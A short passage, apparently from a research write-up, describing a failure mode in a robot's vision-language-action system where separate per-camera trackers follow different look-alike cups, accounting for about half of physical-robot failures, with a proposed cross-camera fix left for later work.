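The system can also bind one goal to two objects. It searches and tracks separately in each of the robot's three cameras, so if a cup is partly hidden, one tracker can follow a look-alike while another follows the right cup, giving the VLA contradictory marks. About half of the failures on the physical robot were of this kind. Lee and colleagues propose choosing a single object across the cameras before marking it, but leave this for later work.
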